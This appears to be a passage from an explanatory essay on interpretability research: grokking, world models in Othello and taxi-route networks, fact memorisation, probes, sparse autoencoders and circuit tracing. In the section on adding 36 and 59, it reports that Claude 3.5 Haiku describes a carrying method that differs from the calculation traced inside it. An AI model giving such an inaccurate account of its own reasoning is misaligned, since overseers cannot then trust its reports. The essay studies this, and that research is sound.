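The largest model in these studies has 32 billion parameters, about a fifth as many as GPT-3 had in 2020. Some findings change with size. Induction heads matter less in bigger networks, and the smaller OLMo-2 models never learned to compare areas. Someone who studied only those smaller models would have concluded that language models never stop relying on the order of the names.

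Public checkpoints also start late and leave wide gaps. OLMo-2's first checkpoint comes after several billion tokens, when the frequency phase is already fading. Chan and colleagues had to repeat the first 1,000 steps of the smallest model's training to see when the phase began, and found it within the first 200 steps on most tasks. Few research groups could afford to do that for a 32-billion-parameter model.

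A test can also fail to detect an ability until long after the model has acquired it. Liu and colleagues put examples in the prompt, so a model that can't yet learn from a prompt will fail even if it knows the answer. That may be part of why copying comes first in their order, since copying is what induction heads do. Snell's result suggests the same, because if a little extra training is enough to bring out an ability, the model probably already had most of what the ability requires.

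Other tests stop being informative too early in training. Cheng and colleagues' models levelled off at about 80% on the grammar test BLiMP after 10 to 25 billion tokens, but kept improving on other tasks until training ended at about 100 billion. Reblitz-Richardson's probe for loaded words reached about 95% by step 4,000 and hardly changed over the next 32,000 steps.

All of these studies observe models during pretraining. Much of the leading models' recent progress came from reinforcement learning, but no comparable public record shows what a leading model learned during that stage and when.

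## Experiments in which the rule to be learned is known

Nobody can write down the complete rule behind ordinary text, so researchers who study a language model have no correct version to compare it with. Some therefore generate their own data from a rule they choose, such as the street map of a city or the law of gravity. They train a network on millions of these examples, then check whether it has learned the rule or a substitute that merely fits the examples.

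### Success long after memorisation

In remainder arithmetic, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. On a twelve-hour clock, 7 + 8 makes 3, because 15 is 3 more than 12. On a clock with 97 positions, 60 + 50 makes 13. The full addition table for that clock has 97 × 97 = 9,409 entries, so an experimenter can train a network on some of them and test it on the rest.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) did this for about a dozen operations. They gave the network each number as an unrelated symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. In their best-known run, a small transformer trained on half of the division table. It got nearly all of those entries right within 1,000 steps, but had very little success on the other half until about step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to master it. They called this delayed success grokking. Someone who stopped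 the run at 50,000 steps could reasonably have concluded that the network could only memorise.

The million-step delay is an extreme case, because Power and colleagues left out weight decay to show how late success can come. Weight decay is a common addition to training that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. In their other experiments, it more than halved the number of examples needed, compared with most of the alternatives they tried.

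The delay also depends on how much of the table the network sees. On one operation, when the training share was close to the minimum that worked, removing 1% of the data lengthened the typical delay by 40–50%. With larger shares, the network succeeds on new entries soon after it succeeds on the training entries, and *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) likewise reports no characteristic delay. The network never learned some rules, such as x³ + xy² + y, where it only memorised the training entries even with 95% of the table.

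### The clock algorithm

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one of these networks computes. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the possible additions on a clock with 113 positions. It generalised after about 10,000 passes through the examples, by turning numbers into angles.

On a twelve-hour clock each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 is 210 degrees and 8 is 240. Their sum is 450 degrees, which is a full turn of 360 plus 90, and 90 degrees is 3 o'clock. A full turn brings the hand back to where it started, so adding the angles gives the remainder without a separate step.

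The network has no part that adds angles directly. It represents each angle by its sine and cosine and combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

The cosines of 210 and 240 degrees are −0.87 and −0.5, and the sines are −0.5 and −0.87. The first identity gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the second gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock.

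The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. On the twelve-hour clock, 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1. With 113 positions, the neighbours would score 0.998, almost as much as the right answer. The network separates them more widely by using five clocks at once. Adding 1 moves the hand 14/113 of a turn on the first clock, and 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 on the others. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

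A mathematical description can fit a network by accident, so Nanda and colleagues tested theirs by removing parts of the network's output. Removing the five clocks reduced performance to chance, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%. Both results would be hard to explain if the network were using some other method.

### Why the jump hides gradual change

Once they knew the final algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could go back through training and measure how much of it was already there.

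| Passes through the examples | What happens inside the network | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It stores the training answers and does not use the clocks | Low |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The clocks form and take over more and more of the work | Still low |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Weight decay removes the stored answers | Jumps to nearly 100% |

Performance on the training pairs hardly changed during the second stage, but removing the clocks lowered it more and more. The network was coming to rely on the clocks even for pairs it had memorised. On new pairs, the stored answers probably added irrelevant scores that outweighed those from the clocks, so accuracy stayed low until the stored answers were gone.

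The network gives up memorising, which already works on every training example, because weight decay favours small parameters and the clocks produce the same answers with smaller ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) summarises the explanation Varma and colleagues proposed in 2023, in which the two methods compete on this efficiency. Memorising requires larger parameters with every extra example, while the clocks need the same size however many examples there are. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had generalised would go back to memorising if training continued on a much smaller set of examples, and it did. Because they predicted such an odd result in advance, their explanation deserves more confidence than one fitted afterwards.

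However, the measurements could not have been used to warn of the jump, because they depend on knowing the finished algorithm. Nanda and colleagues also had no way to predict when the jump would come.

Later papers found grokking in other settings. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) repeats the set-up for multiplication with 113 positions. The network memorised its examples by about pass 500 and generalised between passes 9,000 and 14,000. Multiplying on such a clock amounts to adding exponents. With seven positions, for example, 3³ = 27 leaves 6 once the sevens are removed, and 3⁴ = 81 leaves 4. Adding the exponents gives 3⁷, which leaves 3, as does 6 × 4 = 24. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a diffusion model, a type of network that generates pictures, also grokked addition when the numbers were images, and found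 the same trigonometric identities inside it.

The delay does not always occur. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), all 20 multiplication runs grokked, but a network learning whether a few chosen bits add up to an odd number mastered the training cases and new cases together. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images and ordinary language and removed it from arithmetic, largely by changing the initial size of the parameters.

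Networks can also learn solutions other than the clock. Zhong and colleagues described a variant in 2023, and *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) cites newer work by McCracken and colleagues that treats the solutions of different networks as versions of a single, more abstract algorithm.

### Numbers in a language model

If language models learned as these small networks do, they might be building abilities that no test could yet detect. For *Convergent Evolution* (2026), Fu, Zhou and colleagues trained a transformer with 300 million parameters on ten billion tokens of web text to study how number representations form during pretraining. At intervals, they tested whether a probe could recover a number's remainder after division from the list of values that represents the number in the model. The remainder after division by 2 shows whether a number is odd or even, and the remainder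 after division by 10 is its last digit.

The probe's accuracy rose smoothly. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, it ended at 96 for telling odd from even and 85 for identifying the last digit.

Fu and colleagues found waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers in every model they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the text. An LSTM, the older type of network, had stronger waves than the transformer, yet a probe could not read remainders from it at all. Waves alone are therefore weak evidence of a clock, which makes the removal tests on the small addition network more important.

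They then trained networks of the same size only on addition. Sums up to 999 gave about 500,000 different examples, and training went through them roughly 1,000 times. With one common update rule, the network grokked from one random start and never generalised from another. With numbers of up to nine digits, clock-like structure appeared every time.

The difference comes from the tokens, because the model handles long numbers in blocks of three digits. Adding 700 and 800 in one block gives 500 and a carried 1, so the block keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by 1,000. When the sum is below 1,000, nothing is carried and the block holds the whole sum.

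The contrast suggests why pretraining showed no jump. A network that sees the same small set of examples a thousand times can memorise all of them before it finds the rule. Pretraining mostly supplies new text, and memorising one sentence helps little with the next. But Fu's team measured how a fairly small model represents numbers, so their result does not rule out sudden gains in other skills. Induction heads, for example, form quickly in pretraining.

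### The board inside an Othello model

A network can also learn from sequences produced by a system it never observes directly. In Othello, for example, two players place discs on a board and flip any opposing discs trapped between their own. A list of moves shows where each disc was placed but not its current colour, which may have changed several times.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. They gave it no information about the rules or the board. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To test for memorisation, they trained another copy after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was 0.02%.

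They then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty from the network's internal activity. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums, was wrong on at least 20% of squares, while a probe with an extra layer was wrong on as few as 1.7%. But the second probe is itself a small network, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains the objection that it might compute the board from information about the moves even if the model never does.

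In a better test, Li and colleagues altered the network's internal activity until the probe's output showed one disc flipped, then checked which moves the network predicted to be legal. Those moves fitted the altered board, even for positions that no real game could reach. If the board existed only in the probe, the change should not have had this effect.

A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probe had failed because it was trained to identify each disc's colour. The network instead records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear probe trained on that distinction was right on 99.6% of squares. Adding a fixed list of numbers to the network's activity was enough to flip a disc in its record of the board, and this cut the average number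 of wrong moves, judged against the altered board, from 2.7 to 0.1.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares these probes with a stricter baseline, the accuracy one can reach by guessing the board without working out any flips. The linear black-and-white probe did worse than this baseline, so its 74% accuracy was not evidence that the model represents the board. The mine-or-theirs probe achieved 92% of the possible improvement over the baseline. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, replicated the basic finding with seven language models, including versions of LLaMA and Qwen.

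The network also seems to have learned shortcuts that do not need the complete board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it completed the board. A shortcut may be enough when few squares are empty. Flipping a disc in the network's internal board still changed its predictions correctly in these late positions, so it seems to use the board there too.

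### A map of Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as north or south-west. One network learned from shortest routes, another from slightly varied shortest routes and a third from random wandering. All three chose a legal next turn almost every time, and 97% of the routes produced by the network trained on shortest routes were the shortest possible.

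Legal moves can be poor evidence that a program has learned a map of the board. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A program that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

They therefore used two harder tests. In the first, two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination. Any continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other, so the network should accept the same continuations for both. In the second, the two routes end at different places, so the network should accept some continuations for one and not the other. The network trained on wandering routes scored almost perfectly on the second test but 0.50 out of 1 on the first. The network trained on shortest routes did badly on both.

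Researchers tried to draw the map implied by the routes from the network trained on random walks. To fit those routes, they had to add streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. Random errors can't explain this, because when the researchers added errors to correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan.

The shortest-route network also handled detours poorly. When the experimenters replaced 1% of turns with the legal turn the network considered least likely, the share of its routes that were valid fell from 99% to 66%. When they replaced 10% of turns, it fell to 6%.

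Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the same network trained on wandering routes and found a good map inside it. From its internal activity, they could identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy, and could usually predict which intersection a given street led to. They also changed the taxi's position as represented inside the network, without changing the route it was given. In 93% of 200 cases, the network then chose a turn that was correct for the false position, which it never did without the edit.

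The network's errors came mostly from misidentifying the current intersection. It represents more than 4,500 intersections in far fewer independent directions, so their representations overlap. On a long ride, the signal for the current intersection can weaken until the signal for another is stronger, and the network then makes a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. This was likely in the map-drawing test because the shortest route for each trip was typically 32 moves, whereas training rides usually began nine moves from their destination.

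Beckmann and colleagues also examined 146 pairs of routes from the same-place test. The network had correctly placed both routes at the same intersection in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. Strengthening the signal for the correct position throughout a ride raised the test score from 0.52 to 0.69 and success on detours from 63% to 72%. This only partly fixed the problem, so weak position signals are probably not the whole explanation.

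Their defence does not extend to the other networks:

| Routes used in training | Score on the same-place test | Intersections they could read reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 12.7% |
| Varied shortest | 0.05 | 17.1% |
| Random wandering | 0.50 | 99.6% |

So the network that gives the best directions has one of the worst maps. Efficient routes keep to the same main streets, while wandering routes also cover side streets and the ways back from a wrong turn. The network's design matters too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports large gains on the taxi task from adding layers and almost none from making each layer wider.

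The network's routes alone could not show whether it had learned a bad map or had learned a good one and kept making mistakes in following it. The difference matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know what the network learned, though it hardly matters to a passenger.

### Kepler without Newton

Planetary orbits are a harder test because two different rules predict them. Kepler described the orbits as ellipses. Newton explained them by a force that is proportional to the product of the two masses and falls with the square of the distance between them. Newton's law also applies to falling stones and tides.

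In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. The model predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly. They then trained it briefly to output the gravitational force on each planet, and used a program to search for the formula that best described its answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none made physical sense. One made the force proportional to the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass. When the program was applied to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time.

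That comparison was somewhat unfair to the transformer. The force depends on the planet's own mass, but the planet's positions give almost no information about that mass, because a light planet and a heavier one follow nearly the same path around a sun. Still, missing information can't explain the whole result, since three of the five formulas left out distance altogether.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the failure to how positions were represented. The experimenters had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given the network a separate symbol for each, with nothing to show which intervals were neighbours. The network learned their order only roughly, and without accurate positions it could not calculate distances.

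Liu's team used ordinary numbers instead and added a little noise during training so that small errors would not build up. Their network then learned orbits well, but when it was given 100 past positions, it learned Kepler's solution. Linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost exactly and the forces less well. When the network was given only the last two positions, the probes recovered the forces almost exactly and the dimensions of the ellipse less well.

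A standard approximation shows why two positions favour Newton:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the acceleration due to gravity bends it. Two points are too few to determine an ellipse, but they are enough for this formula. With 100 points, a network can fit the ellipse, and Liu and colleagues found that this gave more accurate long-range predictions. Training rewards prediction, so it did not favour the deeper law.

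A network can thus learn something true about its data and still lack the rule that would carry over to new problems. The reply is also only a limited defense of the original model, because Liu's team simplified the solar systems and used probes but did not repeat the test of learning forces as a new task. They also chose a context of two positions because they already knew Newton's law, an advantage that someone looking for an unknown law would not have.

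### How facts get into the parameters

Some of what a model learns follows no rule. A person's name does not determine where that person was born, so a model has to store the fact. Nicolas Zucchet and colleagues (2025) studied this in *How do language models learn facts?*, using invented biographies that gave each person a birthplace, a university, an employer and other attributes.

Their models first learned which answers were common. If there are 200 equally common birthplaces, a model that has learned only how common each one is gives each a probability of 0.5%, for a loss of about 5.3 on the birthplace. Performance stayed at this level for a while before the models began to learn facts about individuals. During this plateau, attention heads were forming the circuits that look up a fact from a name. The models were learning how to retrieve facts before they had many to retrieve, which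 is another case of progress that did not show in the score.

The plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others, as they do in real text. The model began giving confident wrong answers about unfamiliar people at the same time as it began giving correct answers about familiar ones. Training the finished model on new people quickly damaged what it had stored about the earlier ones. This is one reason developers can't simply add facts to a model after each conversation.

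In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), John Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can store by training transformers on random strings, which contain no pattern to generalise. If a string takes 1,000 bits to record and only 300 with the trained model's help, the model has stored 700 bits of it. As they added more strings, the total stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter raised this only from about 3.5 to 3.8.

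Models need more parameters to store facts than that figure implies, or at least more training. Allen-Zhu and Li found in 2024 that models trained on invented biographies stored about two bits of knowledge per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, and about one bit after 100 times.

If the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter, which comes from much smaller models, also holds for the version of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, that model could store about 29 billion bits. Encoding text with predictions as good as Chinchilla's takes roughly 2.8 bits per token, so the model could store about ten billion tokens, less than 0.1% of the 15 trillion it was trained on. Most of its success on ordinary text must therefore come from patterns that many texts share. But ten billion tokens would fill 100,000 long books, so the model could still store many particular passages word for word.

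On real text, Morris's team found that models memorised individual examples until their capacity was full. As the training set grew beyond that point, the models memorised less and began to generalise. The team calls this grokking too, but weight decay pushed the addition network towards the clock while it still had plenty of capacity to memorise. The network had about 227,000 parameters, which by the team's estimate could store about 800,000 bits, thirty times the roughly 26,000 needed for its training answers.

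### From small models to large ones

One clear case is enough to show that something is possible, even if the network is small. The Othello network shows that a system trained only to predict sequences can build a model of what produced them, and the addition network shows that gradient descent can find an algorithm nobody wrote.

These experiments don't establish how often this happens in a large language model. GPT-3 has about 770,000 times as many parameters as the addition network, and it learned thousands of tasks together. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to decode a single circuit, and they warn that bigger models have more circuits, and larger ones. A language model could use the right rule for one task, a shortcut for another and both for a third.

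Findings about the choice of training data may carry over to language models better than the details of any circuit. In the same-place and different-place tests, Vafa and colleagues found that an Othello network trained on random games did well, while one trained on championship games did badly. That comparison alone is weak, because the first network had about 20 million games and the second had fewer than 150,000. But the taxi network trained on varied shortest routes had 31 million examples and still learned a poor map. Skilled behaviour leaves out most of the mistakes that would reveal how a world works. Language models may face the same problem, because people write most text for a purpose, although the internet also contains many mistakes and corrections.

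Vafa and colleagues also tried their tests on large language models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed the arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other, scoring only 0.21 out of 1. GPT-4 came before reasoning models, so this score is a poor guide to current systems. The taxi dispute also makes the score harder to interpret, because a network with a good internal map had failed the same kind of test.

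## What has been found inside trained models

Beckmann and colleagues could defend the taxi network because they could compare what they found inside it with a street map. Researchers who examine a language model have no such map, so they have to work out what its internal numbers represent, and then whether the model uses them.

### From reading a network to changing it

The probe is the oldest tool for looking inside trained models, and a successful probe shows only that some information is present, not that the model uses it. The pixels of a photograph contain the information that it shows a cat, and a good classifier can read it from them, but nothing in the photograph uses it. In 2021 Elazar and colleagues tested whether BERT, a language model from 2018, uses the information that probes find in it. They erased one kind of grammatical information at a time, such as whether a word is a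 noun or a verb, from the model's internal activity and measured how much worse it became at filling in missing words. How well a probe could read a kind of information did not predict how much worse the model did without it.

A probe also finds only what the experimenter thought to look for. Researchers can instead start from the network's own parts, such as its neurons. A neuron is one of the numbers that a layer computes, and it becomes large when the layer's input matches a certain pattern. Many neurons seem to respond to several patterns. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a small language model in which one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

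The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. It represents each concept as a direction, which is a particular mixture of neuron values. Two neurons can hold three concepts if the directions are 120 degrees apart, like the blades of a wind turbine. When one concept is present at strength 1, measuring along its own direction gives 1, and measuring along either other direction gives −0.5, which the network can set to zero. When two concepts are present together, each measures only 0.5. Superposition therefore suits concepts that rarely occur together, as is true of most pairs.

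To undo this packing, Bricken and colleagues trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the neuron values x from a long list of candidate directions:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction, each f is how strongly that direction is present, and b is a fixed starting point. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the f's. The penalty pushes most of the f's to zero. Researchers call the resulting directions features. Bricken's team got more than 4,000 features from 512 neurons, including separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew.

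An interpretable feature is weak evidence that the network learned something. Autoencoders applied to untrained networks with random parameters also produce many features that automated scoring rates as interpretable, perhaps because a random network preserves some of the structure in the text.

The next step is to find out which features cause which. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replace the layers of neurons with a substitute made of features, trained to give the same outputs. For a given prompt, they can calculate how much each feature contributes to a later one by multiplying its strength by the weight of the connection between them. A feature of strength 3 with a connection weight of 0.5 adds 1.5 to the later feature's input. These contributions form a graph from the words of the prompt to the answer.

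Running on its own, the largest substitute for an 18-layer model picked the same next token as the original only about half the time. The researchers therefore add back what the substitute misses on each prompt, as unexplained contributions. They also take as given which earlier tokens each attention head draws on, so the graph can't explain why the head draws on those tokens.

A graph of a substitute model is only a hypothesis about the real model, which researchers can test by changing the real model's activity. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. When a prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers Austin, and the graph showed features for Texas between those for Dallas and Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and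 put in those for California, the model answered Sacramento, which showed that it was using the state as an intermediate step.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In the same paper, Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model answers 36 + 59 without writing out any steps. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activating a feature for a sum of about 92. The other determines the last digit, with a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 activating features for answers ending in 5. The two paths then combine to give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

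To identify these features, the researchers ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and plotted each feature's strength on a square grid. Sums of about 92 lie near one diagonal, so the size feature appears as a diagonal band. The last-digit feature appears as dots spaced ten apart in each direction.

Once the last digit is fixed, the possible answers are ten apart, so the estimate of size must be off by less than five. Rounding both numbers to the nearest ten would be too crude, because 40 + 60 makes 100, which is equally far from 95 and 105. The size path avoids this problem because some of its features are more precise.

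School addition also relies on a memorised table of one-digit sums, but a pupil who adds 6 and 9 writes down 5 and carries 1 to the tens column. Haiku gets the tens digit from its estimate and never carries.

The last-digit feature also works outside arithmetic exercises. The journal *Polymer* published its first volume in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When Haiku predicts the year in a citation of that volume, the feature for 6 and 9 is active again. Replacing it with the feature for 9 and 9 changed the last digit of the answer to 8, the last digit of 9 + 9. The model had evidently learned something more general than the answers to sums in its training data.

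When asked how it got 95, Haiku describes the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. It probably learned the calculation and the explanation separately. Much text on the web explains carrying, and a model trained to predict text will learn to produce such explanations. Training it to predict the number after an equals sign rewards any method that gives the right number. The mismatch between explanation and calculation applies to answers given at once, though. If the model writes out the carrying before it answers, the written steps become part of its input, and it may well use those steps to get the answer.

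Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave useful insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. According to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, the method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short, simple prompts.

Nikankin and colleagues had found something similar in 2024 in several open models, including versions of Llama 3, and called it a "bag of heuristics". They studied neurons instead of features. Each important neuron responds to a simple pattern in the problem and raises the probability of a set of answers. Suppose one neuron raises the probability of answers from 150 to 180, another of answers from 140 to 160, and a third of all answers ending in 8. Only 158 gets a boost from all three. Switching off the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy more on the problems it applied to than on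 others. Checkpoints of Pythia showed that such heuristics already accounted for most of the model's arithmetic accuracy early in training.

Haiku's method is more orderly than the word "bag" implies, because a good enough estimate of the sum's size plus its exact last digit always gives the right answer. In 2025 Kantamneni and Tegmark described three mid-sized models, some of which Nikankin's team had also studied, as using the clock algorithm instead, with clocks that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. These accounts overlap, because a clock that repeats every 10 numbers gives the last digit and one that repeats every 100 gives a rough size. A neuron that one team lists as a heuristic could therefore be part of another team's clock.

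### Do different models learn the same thing?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks improve, their internal representations converge, because all of them are modelling the same world. If they are right, researchers may not have to start again with each new model.

Researchers gave about a thousand pictures to vision networks and the pictures' captions to language models. For each picture, they listed the ten others that a vision network represented most similarly. They then listed the ten captions that a language model represented most similarly to that picture's caption, and counted how many items matched across the two lists. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more the lists overlapped, even for vision networks trained without any text.

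However, the highest overlap was only about 0.16, or fewer than two neighbours in ten. Random lists would give about 0.01, so the agreement is real. Huh and colleagues left it open whether 0.16 means strong agreement hidden by noise or weak agreement. The test was also easy because it used only a thousand pictures. In such a small collection, the nearest neighbours of a picture of a dog are mostly other animals, and two networks can agree on that without agreeing on finer distinctions.

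Later tests have narrowed the claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed in 2026 that some common similarity measures give higher scores to bigger networks for purely statistical reasons. After they corrected for this, the apparent convergence in overall structure largely disappeared, but the agreement about which items are neighbours remained. The evidence is stronger for models that handle only text. Jha and colleagues (2025) learned to translate one model's numerical representations of text into another's without any matched pairs of examples, and the results were often very close to the second model's own representations. But those models had been trained on much the same kind of text, which may explain the similarity.

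All these measures compare distances between items, and rotating the axes does not change those distances. Two models could therefore arrange every concept identically even if no neuron in one resembled any neuron in the other.

### The return to single neurons

Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers gave up on neurons too early. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. Cammarata now estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. The estimate counts a neuron's positive and negative values separately because they often have different jobs.

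In this account, most neurons that seem to mix unrelated things first detected one of them and later came to detect the others. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might call that mixture arbitrary.

The best evidence against superposition comes from InceptionV1, an image network whose last layer originally had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained it with later design improvements meant to help deep layers learn, and 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. The size of the network and its training data were unchanged, so a shortage of neurons can't have been why the originals were hard to interpret. This result is strong, but it covers only one image network. The 90% figure for language models comes from preliminary checks,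 and Cammarata says it depends on how broadly one defines "one thing". A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

A sympathetic reader can find a theme in almost any collection of texts, so a description of a neuron should be tested by what it predicts. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents describe neurons in a related model, then tested the descriptions. Given only a description, a second model was 95% accurate at distinguishing passages that activate the neuron from random text. This is fairly easy, since random text seldom mentions a neuron's topic, such as Colorado. More impressively, agents used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in ten billion tokens of ordinary text.

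Tigges and colleagues also found that the model barely uses most of its neurons at any one moment. When they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the main group of neurons to zero, the loss rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. An explanation with that many parts would be impossible for a person to follow, even if every neuron had a clear function.

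*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026), a paper from Anthropic, focuses more on what neurons contribute to a model's running state than on what activates them. It takes this approach because a neuron always adds the same list of numbers to that state, multiplied by how active the neuron is. For example, one neuron in a Llama model is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. The two inputs seem unrelated, but the neuron makes the word "John" more likely in both cases.

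They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. This does not confirm Cammarata's 90% figure, because a neuron could contribute one concept in one case and an unrelated one in another without ever contributing both at once. According to the second part of Shone and Dunlap's work, neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as methods that need extra training, but they usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

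Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that explanations made of neurons can be as compact as those made of autoencoder features. If neurons are good enough units, researchers can trace causes in the model itself and avoid the errors of a substitute model. The team then built a method for doing this.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

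Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley think this optimism is premature. Their paper *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compares small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs that pixel's colour, and running it for every pixel produces the picture.

Some of their networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor chose a favourite from a set of random variations, the site made new variations of the network that produced it, and other visitors could continue from there. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent to train a network of the same design to draw that skull, until its picture was practically identical to the original.

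The researchers then changed one parameter at a time and redrew the picture. In the bred network, one parameter opened and closed the mouth and another made an eye wink, while the rest of the skull kept its shape. In the trained network, most changes distorted the whole picture in ways unrelated to the parts of a face.

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation "fractured" and "entangled". It is fractured because the network draws the left and right halves of a symmetrical picture separately. It is entangled because one parameter affects features that should be independent. They suspect that large models have the same problem. If a model stored one rule in many separate pieces, correcting a mistake in one piece would leave the others wrong, and the model could fail on unusual cases that no piece covers.

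The experiment shows that two networks can produce the same output but be organized very differently inside. It is much weaker evidence that gradient descent normally produces disorganized networks. The trained network only had to reproduce one picture, not handle new cases, so training put little pressure on it to represent the symmetry of faces. The small addition network was trained on thousands of examples with a penalty on large parameters, and gradient descent led it to a single method that worked for every example.

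The comparison was also uneven. The bred network already drew the skull, so the trained network had to copy a shape that suited the other network. And Picbreeder's visitors, who chose among variations, favoured networks whose variations looked good. Kumar and colleagues accept much of this and build their argument on it, since they believe that a long search without a fixed goal leads to better-organised networks. But that makes the comparison better evidence about how people guided the search than about gradient descent in general. Changing one parameter at a time could also miss an orderly structure spread over many parameters.

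Language models may be fractured even though people can read their parts. Shone and Dunlap found that one usually has to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact. Some of the neurons may duplicate others.

### Turning activity into text

Nobody has yet assembled such pieces into an account of a whole language model, and the leading teams no longer make that their main aim. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that it was turning away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Anthropic's team followed on 3 December 2026 with *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey (2026) writes there that the team had aimed to understand a network's mechanisms fully, which has proved difficult, and that it now favours work likely to help with safety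 immediately or within six to 18 months.

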